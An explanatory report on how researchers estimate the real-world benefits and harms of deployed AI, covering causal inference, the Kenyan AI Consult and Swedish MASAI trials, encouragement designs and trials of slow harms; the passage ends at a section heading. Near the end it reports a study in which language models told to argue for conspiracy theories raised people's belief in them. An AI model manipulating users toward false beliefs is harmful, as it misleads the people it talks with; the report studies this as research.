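# Measuring the benefit and harm that deployed AI systems have caused

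## What it means to say that an AI system caused a benefit or a harm

Hospitals, schools, firms and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People claim that a tutoring program raised exam marks, that a coding assistant saved a firm months of work, or that a chatbot made a lonely person lonelier. Measuring the benefit and harm of deployed AI means testing such claims against evidence about the people concerned. Most of the methods come from medicine, economics and statistics, where researchers developed them to study drugs, job-training schemes and changes in the law. The tests that developers run before releasing a model are different because they measure what the model produces, not what happens to the people who use it.

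A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A chain of clinics installs an AI assistant that reads clinicians' notes as they type and warns of possible mistakes. Reviewers find errors in 12 of every 100 visits before the installation and in 9 of every 100 six months after it. The vendor announces that the assistant prevented three errors per 100 visits.

The claim compares what happened in the clinics with the assistant to what would have happened if the same clinicians had seen the same patients over the same six months without it. Reviewers could count the errors in the first case, but nobody can count them in the second, the counterfactual, because it never took place. The vendor has used the error rate from before the installation as a stand-in. If the clinics had been improving for years and would have reached 8 errors per 100 visits on their own, then the assistant added one error per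 100 visits, even though the vendor's chart shows errors falling. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, illustrate the same pattern with outcomes that were already improving, where a before–after comparison shows a gain but a comparison with the projected earlier trend shows a loss.

Statisticians define two possible outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the outcome with the AI system, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). If a visit would contain one error without the assistant and none with it, then Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 and the effect is −1, meaning that the assistant prevented one error. Jerzy Neyman proposed these "potential outcomes" in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to studies without randomisation.

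Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both results for the same person. A child who spends the year on a new arithmetic course, for example, cannot also spend it on the old one. Holland described two ways around this problem. The first is to assume that the thing being tested stays the same, as when a scientist trusts laboratory equipment to behave today as it did yesterday and tries one setting and then the other. That assumption suits an AI model on its own fairly well, since an engineer can give a fresh copy the same prompt under two different settings. It suits people badly, because a clinician who has read a warning cannot see the patient again as if they had not read it. Researchers studying people therefore usually need Holland's second way, which is to estimate the average effect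 across a group instead of the effect on each person.

### Why groups can stand in for individuals

The average effect over a population is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over everyone in it. Because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The left side requires both results from each person, while the right side requires only two averages, which can come from different people if the two groups are alike. The surest way to make them alike is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI system, so that the groups differ systematically in nothing else. The results of the clinicians without the assistant then show what the clinicians with it would have done without it, apart from chance differences between the groups, which matter less as the groups grow.

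An average effect can hide benefits and harms that cancel out. Suppose a trial finds errors in 10 of every 100 visits, both with and without an AI assistant. The assistant may have changed nothing, or it may have prevented all ten errors that clinicians would have made and caused ten others. The trial's data are equally consistent with both possibilities, because each visit is observed only with the assistant or only without it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that identifying the people who benefit requires a further assumption, for example that the system never makes anybody worse off. That assumption can't help researchers measure harm, because it rules harm out. Researchers can compare averages within groups that they name in advance, such as junior and senior clinicians, though this requires many more participants.

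Without random assignment, a comparison of users with non-users mixes the effect with something else:

E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users]).

The vertical bar means "among". The term in brackets is the gap there would have been between the two groups if nobody had used the AI system. If pupils who use an AI tutor score 70 and the others score 60, but the users would have scored 68 without it, the tutor added 2 marks. The other 8 marks of the gap would have existed anyway.

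Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the use of the AI system and the result. For example, American courts introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial during a wider movement of prosecutorial reform, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which of the two reduced jail populations. A selection effect is a bias that arises when the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that early adopters of a tool tend to have more technical skill or motivation than people who hold back, so their results make the tool look more beneficial than it would be for others.

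Spillover is an effect of one person's use of AI on people who were not using it or were in the comparison group. For example, if an employee with AI access shares AI-written templates with colleagues who lack it, their work improves too. The measured difference between the groups then shrinks, even though the total benefit has grown. Randomising individuals does not solve this problem, because a person's outcome without AI access, Y(0), now depends on who else has the system. Researchers can instead randomise whole teams, schools or clinics, though this requires a larger study.

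### From a model's output to a person's life

Evidence about an AI system can concern four separate things: what the model can do, what might go wrong, what people did with it, and what happened to them as a result. Evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another. A benchmark, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, measures capability. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, reveals what might go wrong but not how often it does. Usage logs, the provider's records of conversations and actions on its system, show what people did. A log of a million conversations about chest pain would not show how many of those people reached a hospital sooner, or later, than they otherwise would have. Evidence of that effect requires a comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system.

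A model's output affects what happens to a person through what the user does, or doesn't do, after reading it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful information is lost between the model and the user's decision. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 adults in the UK had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use either one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge.

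When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, the same models named one in 66 to 73% of cases. Part of the reason seems to be that participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants then had to choose from the model's suggestions, and their final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Participants without the models had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and they chose the right course of action about as often as those who used the models. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them, and tests with simulated patients predicted people's results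 only weakly.

Developers have since replaced those three models, and nobody in the study was ill, so its figures are weak evidence about a health chatbot of late 2026. The gap between a model's score and its users' results is more likely to last, though newer evidence does not yet settle whether it has closed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) discusses Bean's result alongside an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, in which the product directed more than half of the emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. That result is worrying, but the evaluation is another test of outputs, with no comparison group of people who did not use the product.

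The chain can also break later. Liu and colleagues describe a large randomised pilot in which some employment caseworkers saw a tool's suggestion of the best programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it. The chain held at Georgia State University, where a six-year randomised trial found that an advising scheme that used data to direct advisers' attention raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's system for flagging likely school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. Part of the difference may be that Georgia State's scheme gave students advice, which a risk score alone does not provide.

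Where along this chain researchers take their measurement decides what they can conclude. A process measure records how people did their work, such as errors in notes or lines of code. An outcome measure records what finally happened to people, such as recovery, earnings or exam results. Process measures have real advantages. They arrive within days, and the events they count are common enough for a trial of moderate size to detect a change, whereas deaths and lasting injuries are mercifully rare. But somebody has to show that the process measure moves with the outcome. Wilder and Zhou complain that health projects often report whether people engaged with messages, because the platform already records that, and leave the link to health unargued. (How to read a trial of a clinical assistant in Kenya, which the next section describes, turns largely on this difference.)

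A poor stand-in can even reverse an evaluation's conclusion. One widely used algorithm for enrolling patients in extra care appeared fair to Black and white patients when evaluators measured need by cost. But Black patients incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they faced more barriers to care, and more direct measures of need revealed a large disparity.

### Compared with what?

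So far Y(0) has meant "without the AI system", which could describe several different situations. Holland wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", so researchers have to state a comparison condition, the alternative against which they measure the effect. It might be no AI at all, internet search, an older model or a rival's model.

Another invented example shows how much depends on the choice. A city offers residents a chat assistant that helps them apply for housing support. A trial with four groups counts how many of every 100 people in each group submit a correct application. In the group with the assistant, 70 do.

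| Comparison condition | Correct applications per 100 under that condition | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: the form and its printed notes | 40 | +30 |
| Internet search | 65 | +5 |
| A rival's model | 70 | 0 |

All three effects are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The effect of 30 is relevant to an official deciding whether to put the assistant in a library for residents who have no other help. The effect of 5 measures what AI has added for people who already had a search engine. The effect of 0 is relevant to a city choosing between suppliers, and to a company that wants to know what its decision to release the product has changed.

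To estimate the effect of withdrawing the assistant, the city would have to know what users would do instead. Say 10,000 residents use it, of whom 1,000 would fill in the form without help, 4,000 would search the web and 5,000 would use the rival. If the effects in the table hold for each group, withdrawal would mean 300 fewer correct applications in the first group, 200 fewer among the searchers and no change among the rest. The total loss would be 500, whereas the comparison with no AI would give 3,000. (The section on totals for society discusses how to divide credit between two models that could each replace the other.) The same method applies to harms. If the assistant's bad advice spoils six applications in 100, and web pages would have spoiled six as well, the assistant has added no harm relative to search, even though its advice still spoiled those six applications.

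Real trials produce this pattern. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. The therapy chatbot lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no intervention. ChatGPT lowered them by 0.44, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.47, but a buyer who already has ChatGPT would learn almost nothing from it. However, the trial was a small pilot designed to detect only very large effects, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for either chatbot.

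The same caution applies to comparisons with an older model. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) randomly assigned 156 people in the chat group of an experiment to either gpt-4.1-mini or one of two newer models. Satisfaction and search time did not differ detectably between the models, but the margin of error for search time was wider than the estimated difference.

Without an algorithm, a public institution would seldom do nothing. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what it would do instead, which is usually a mixture of priority categories, written rules and staff discretion. A biased risk score may or may not be an improvement on a more biased judge, and we can't tell which from the score's error rate alone.

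According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a sound claim should fit into one sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The vendor's claim of "prevented three errors per 100 visits" leaves out most of these.

### Deployment as an intervention

Several groups of researchers want their field to treat the release of an AI system as medicine treats a new therapy, as an intervention with effects to estimate. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI as an intervention* that developers of medical AI start from the patient outcome they hope to improve and work backwards to the model. Their example is a model that detects structural heart disease from a cheap electrocardiogram. Developers can check its answers only on patients who also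 had an expensive echocardiogram, so they measure its accuracy on people whom a doctor had already chosen to examine further, not on the unexamined patients it could help most. Even an accurate warning helps patients only if it changes their treatment.

Wilder and Zhou attribute the neglect to academic incentives. They argue that venues for research on AI for social impact give the clearest credit to projects that invent a new method and deploy it. Deployment then becomes the goal, and reviewers do not always ask whether the system helped anyone. Machine-learning conferences do not require researchers to preregister a field trial by publishing their analysis plan before they collect data, though many journals in other fields do. Wilder and Zhou would let researchers either call their work a pilot test and claim only that the system proved workable, or claim an impact and use a study design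 that supports the claim.

Their evidence comes from review criteria rather than a count of papers, so it is stronger evidence that the incentive exists than of how many researchers act on it. Reviews of medical AI come closer to a count. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers 96 uses of chatbots by the public to find health information. Most of the articles judged the chatbot's text or asked people about their perceptions and use, and any gains they reported were typically in readability or short-term comprehension. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* describes earlier trials of clinical AI as small, often confined to one centre, and reliant on unvalidated endpoints.

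Trials are slow and expensive, and developers may replace a model before its trial ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) acknowledges the limits of treating every model as a separate intervention. It instead relates outcomes to how well a model predicts for different subgroups of cases, on the assumption that users learn where it is reliable. Evidence about one model could then help estimate the effects of the next. But this works only if a model's accuracy reliably predicts its users' results, and Bean and colleagues found that link to be weak for medical chatbots.

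## Randomised trials inside a working service

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested one AI tool in two randomised studies. In the first, published in 2025, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. In the second, published in 2026, researchers followed patients for two weeks and found no measurable change in how often treatment failed.

The tool, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' electronic medical record. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Each time the officer finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The officer then sees a green signal for no concern, a yellow one for advice they may open, or a red one for a warning they have to acknowledge before going on. The officer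 still makes every decision.

### Whom to assign, and to what

Researchers planning a trial first choose the unit of assignment, which is the person or group randomly assigned to a condition. Penda could have randomised patients, officers or whole clinics. Randomising patients would have made the tool's effect harder to measure, because an officer who reads a warning about one feverish child will remember it when treating the next, even if the tool is off. Randomising clinics would have stopped officers with the tool from influencing colleagues without it, but 16 clinics are very few to divide into two similar groups. Both studies therefore randomised officers.

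Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report the earlier study in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had the tool. It ran silently for the others, so that the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

The comparison group received usual care. Penda gave officers in the AI group the software and, from March, coaching, help from enthusiastic colleagues and personal scores showing how often they left a red warning unresolved. In February, before this support began, treatment errors were 4.3% lower in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain. In the main period, they were 12.7% lower. The later figure reflects both the software and the support, so it isn't a reliable estimate for a clinic that only installs the software.

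To count errors, 108 doctors who did not know which officers had the tool read the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. (The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its own table add up to 39,579.)

These are process measures, and the doctors could judge only what the officers had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better, so part of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better treatment. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

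Penda's staff called patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff got answers for fewer than 40% of visits, so Korom and colleagues treated this result as exploratory.

### Fixing the outcome and following the patients

To fill that gap, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the ordinary record. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, patients needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

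PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary by the non-profit organisation that sponsored the trial, described the planned outcomes and the follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 before enrolment began. Such a commitment matters because chance produces "significant" results when researchers test many outcomes. If a tool does nothing and they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Kenyan trial had many secondary outcomes, and one of them, the share of patients whom officers classed as at risk of diabetes, did differ significantly. Nobody had predicted it, and it deserves little weight. (A later section covers the deliberate selection of favourable outcomes.)

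The callers did not know which officers had the tool. Two family doctors, also unaware of the assignment, judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers lost touch with 90 of 9,702 patients, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. The result would change only if these patients had fared far worse than the rest.

The researchers then compared the groups as assigned, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. If they had dropped the officers who ignored the warnings, the AI group would have been left with the more careful officers, whose patients might have done better even without AI. Randomisation would then no longer have ensured a fair comparison between the groups.

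The analysis did not fully follow that principle. It left out 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups, 570 whose officers had not consented, and 254 who had seen several officers from the same group. Officers may hand over sicker patients more often, so excluding patients who saw more than one officer can introduce bias. But the 254 came almost equally from the two groups, so a large bias is unlikely.

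Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. Dividing the odds with AI by the odds without it gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.08, which leans slightly against the tool. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which leans in the tool's favour.

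### Why adjustment reverses the direction

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. In the 2025 study, Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not mention doing so separately for each clinic. The analysis included 329 patients with AI and 24 without at the Kawangware clinic, 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 1,088 and 401 at Zimmerman.

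If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, such an imbalance distorts the totals. Invented numbers for two clinics show how:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

Patients with AI do better in each clinic but worse overall, because most patients with AI attended clinic B, where failure is common. This is Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. The Kenyan analysis also adjusted for differences between officers, so the mix of clinics may not explain the whole shift from 1.08 to 0.77.

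The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it relies on a statistical model to correct a problem that assignment within clinics would have prevented. Kawangware, for instance, had 24 comparison patients, among whom about 0.5 treatment failures would be expected, so they provide almost no information about that clinic. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the common average.

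Public accounts of the trial presented the result differently. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%. The most useful summary is the adjusted absolute range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

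### How many patients a trial needs

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, because they share that officer's habits and often a clinic. Ninety patients of one officer therefore carry less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. The design effect is the factor by which a trial has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between officers rather than between patients of the same officer. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and grouping patients by officer loses no precision. If ρ is 1, all of an officer's patients have the same outcome, so the design effect is m and each officer's patients together provide only as much information as one patient.

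Agweyu and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For independent patients, the standard formula is

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01 this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 per group and 4,600 in total. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the total to 6,900, and a 10% loss of patients, which raises it to 7,700. Their target was 9,000, or 90 patients for each of 100 officers. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies that ρ is only 0.5 ÷ 89, or 0.0056, so even a tiny resemblance between patients makes the trial half as large again.

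Each additional patient seen by the same officer adds less information than the last. However many patients an officer sees, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent patients, which here is about 178. One hundred officers can therefore provide at most the equivalent of 17,800 independent patients. If ρ were the same for clinics, 16 clinics could provide at most about 2,850, so a trial that randomised whole clinics could not have reached the 4,600 it needed, however long it ran.

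The table applies the same formula to other outcomes, keeping 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 and a 10% loss.

| Rate without AI → with AI | Independent patients | Patients needed | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 30% (a common error in notes) | 700 | 1,200 | 13 |
| 2% → 1% (treatment failure, as planned) | 4,600 | 7,700 | 86 |
| 2% → 1.5% (a smaller fall in treatment failure) | 21,600 | 36,000 | 400 |
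| 0.4% → 0.3% (death or admission to hospital) | 109,500 | 182,000 | 2,000 |

In the three rows that show a fall of a quarter, the number of patients needed grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the event. The last row is close to what happened in the trial, where 17 patients without AI and 14 with it died or went into hospital. The interval for that odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are compatible with the tool preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them, so the abstract's statement that AI assistance "was safe" is stronger than the evidence supports. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

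### Better notes, same health

AI Consult again improved the notes in the 2026 trial, but treatment failure did not fall measurably. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes higher with the tool, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each.

Part of the explanation is that the trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, a large effect to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. If a quarter of treatment failures result from officers' errors and the tool prevents 13% of those, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 19.4. That would be a real benefit, about 260 fewer failures across Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, but a trial of 9,000 patients could not detect it. Agweyu and colleagues also blame an event rate "lower than anticipated", but that explains less, because they had planned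 for 2% in the comparison group and observed 2.0%.

Another part of the explanation is that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without treatment, as one of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement, so a better treatment plan often leads to the same recovery. The tool's advice also has to change what officers do if it is to affect patients. Reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those visits. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference.

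Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of good care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were *less* likely to seek care elsewhere than patients given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one may go home satisfied. A tool that leads officers to write fewer such prescriptions could cause more patients to return with complaints, and the 2026 trial would have counted some of them as failures.

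Spillover may have shrunk the difference further. One clinician in the 2025 study reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A bigger worry is that the 2025 rollout ended on 18 April and enrolment for the new trial began in the same company on 22 April. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's opening check was red had fallen from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that officers had learned to avoid some mistakes. Any of them who then joined the comparison group would have brought that learning with them.

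The evidence supports the claim that the tool improves notes and plans, but does not prove that it helps patients. A large effect on short-term health is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

### A favourable result with a hard outcome

Researchers in Sweden got a clearer answer about AI in breast cancer screening from the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women. In one group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Sweden. The researchers could randomise individual women because the software can handle each scan separately.

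*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports the primary outcome, interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. As diagnosed disease, they are a more objective outcome than a rating of notes. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

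On its own, that interval shows no clear difference, just as in Kenya. But the Swedish trial tested whether AI was "non-inferior", which the researchers had defined in advance as ruling out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper limit was 18%, so AI narrowly met that test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", a stronger claim than the interval supports. The stronger evidence for AI is that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, while screening caught 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms.

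The two trials are closer than their reputations suggest. MASAI had about 11 times as many participants, but its outcome was about 13 times rarer, so it counted 175 interval cancers against Kenya's 196 treatment failures, and the two intervals are about equally wide in relative terms. The Kenyan upper limit of 1.08 would even have passed a 20% margin if the researchers had set one. What differs is how much "no worse" is worth. In Sweden it means the same safety for much less work. AI Consult replaces nobody's work, and in the 2025 study the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without, so it has to show a benefit to justify its cost. (The section on productivity covers trials of workers' speed.)

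### Products that nobody can withhold

Penda could switch AI Consult off for half its officers. A company whose chatbot is already widely used would struggle to do the same, and people who lost access would probably use a rival's. An encouragement design avoids this problem by leaving the product available to everyone and randomising who is encouraged to use it. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* gives the example of a new feature that every user has, but only one group sees a banner promoting it.

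Imagine a university where every student can use an AI tutor. Half of them, chosen at random, get weekly reminders. In that half 50% use the tutor, against 30% in the other half, and the average exam marks are 62 and 60. The reminders raised marks by 2 points on average, but they changed the behaviour of only a fifth of the students. If the reminders worked only by getting students to use the tutor, that fifth must account for the whole gain:

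effect on those moved = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points

The result does not cover students who would have used the tutor anyway or who ignored the reminders. According to slides from Harvard University, different encouragements persuade different people, so a cash prize and a reminder might give different results that are both correct.

The calculation depends on two assumptions, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains. The first is that nobody does the opposite of what the encouragement suggests, such as a student who gives up the tutor because the reminders are irritating. The second is that the encouragement affects the outcome only through use of the tutor. Dividing by a small number magnifies the error if either assumption fails. If the reminders also prompted students to open their textbooks, and this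 alone raised the average mark by half a point, the estimate would be too high by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5 points. Chance errors also grow fivefold, so the study needs about 25 times as many students as a trial in which everybody follows the assignment.

The same division helps when researchers randomise access but few people take it up. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers offered a health chatbot to randomly chosen patients, and 17.1% of them used it. Among patients who used the chatbot because of the offer, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by an estimated 27 percentage points, about five times the intention-to-treat effect. The intention-to-treat effect is the better guide to what offering the chatbot does. The 27-point estimate describes only a minority who chose to use it, and applying it to a whole population would assume that everybody else would respond in the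 same way. Neither estimate measures whether fewer prescriptions made patients healthier.

### When the model changes before the trial reports

PATH announced the Kenyan trial in March 2025 and expected results by the end of that year, but the paper appeared in June 2026. The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Six days after enrolment ended, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) noted that the company's newer model, o3, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on OpenAI's health benchmark.

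MASAI took longer because it measured interval cancers, which take two years to appear. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which showed that AI had not lowered the number of cancers found at screening. The vendor has since replaced the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version MASAI used with a later one on past scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, against 45.0% for the old version. An update can therefore look better on one measure without changing the outcome the trial was measuring.

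Jonathan Zhang and colleagues propose a way to reuse the old trial in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's cases and compare its predictions with those of the tested model and with the correct answers. They cannot observe what would have happened to each patient under the new model, but they can limit it:

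- Where the new model raises no alert and the old trial has similar cases without an alert, they assume the same outcome as before.
- Where both models raise an alert, they assume that clinicians rely more on whichever model is more accurate for that kind of patient. Greater reliance helps if the alert is right and hurts if it is wrong.
- Where the new model is right and the old one was wrong, they assume that the patient does at least as well as before. Where the new one is wrong and the old one was right, the patient does no better than before.
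- Where no assumption applies, they fill in the worst possible outcome for the lower limit and the best possible one for the upper limit.

Suppose 84 of 100 patients recovered in the trial of the old model. For 70 of the 100, neither model raises an alert, and 63 recover either way. The new model correctly raises an alert for another 20, whom the old model missed. Of these, 12 recovered in the trial, and between 12 and 20 would recover under the new model. The new model also raises false alerts for the remaining 10, of whom 9 recovered in the trial and between 0 and 9 would recover under the new model. In total, between 75 and 92 patients would recover under the new model. That range includes 84, so the old trial cannot show whether the update helps or harms.

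Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated bail decisions, built from data on real defendants, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. For a retrained model, their upper and lower limits were 0.12 apart, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. When they instead lowered the threshold so that the model raised alerts for 80% of defendants rather than 28%, the limits were 0.33 apart, compared with 0.70 for the earlier method. The true value lay inside the limits each time, but the researchers had written the rules for how the simulated judges responded to alerts, and real judges may respond differently.

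A trial of two models can disprove the assumption that correct predictions always help patients, if patients do better under the model that was wrong about them. A trial that does not find this does not prove that the assumption holds for future models. The basic method also needs a known correct answer for every patient, one that the prediction cannot change. Scan readings can meet that condition when later tests confirm or refute them, but most of AI Consult's written advice on history, tests, diagnosis and treatment cannot, so Penda would probably need a new trial to learn how a newer model affects its patients.

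## Trials of slow effects on users: opinion, wellbeing and skill

The trials in Kenya and Sweden looked for benefits to patients, but many worries about chatbots concern harms that would build up slowly in users. Months of conversation might shift users' political opinions, make them lonelier or leave them less able to work unaided. A randomised trial can test for such harms, but researchers cannot set out to injure people, and most trials last weeks rather than years.

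### Studying harm without causing it

Researchers can study a suspected harm by randomly assigning a limit or a feature instead of the harm itself. Suppose a company suspects that long late-night conversations with its companion chatbot harm users' sleep. It would be wrong to push users into such conversations, but the company could recruit adults who already have them and randomly assign some a 30-minute limit. If 34% of the people with the limit and 40% of those without it sleep badly a month later, the limit prevented six cases of bad sleep per 100 people. This is the effect of the limit, not of the chatbot as a whole, since people who reach the limit may switch to another chatbot.

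The comparison group goes without a limit that may protect them. Withholding it is defensible while nobody knows whether it works, and the company can offer it to everyone once the trial ends.

Researchers also watch for signs that tend to come before serious harm, such as lost sleep, less time with friends or a rising score on a dependence questionnaire. Like the process measures in the clinical trials, these signs are useful only if they correlate with the harm itself.

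Before the trial starts, researchers write stopping rules. Under a rule for individuals, anyone whose depression score passes a set level might be taken off the chatbot and called by a clinician. A rule for the whole trial might let an independent committee end it if one group fares much worse than the other. If the committee applied the usual 5% test at each of five evenly spaced looks at the data, it would wrongly flag a harmless chatbot at least once in about 14% of trials. Committees therefore ask for stronger evidence at early looks, although they may accept some extra false alarms to avoid leaving people exposed to a real harm.

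Consent and warnings protect participants too. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on whether AI-written scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, warned participants about serious medical content in both the advertisement and the consent form. Researchers can also restrict the AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) instructed the AI agents in its human experiment not to manipulate, deceive or threaten participants, for example by inventing a celebrity's support for a position. However, a trial with this restriction cannot show what a manipulative AI would do.

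*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a riskier study. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, though a later correction reversed the rise. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the theories.

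### Opinion: one open conversation or eight weeks of hints

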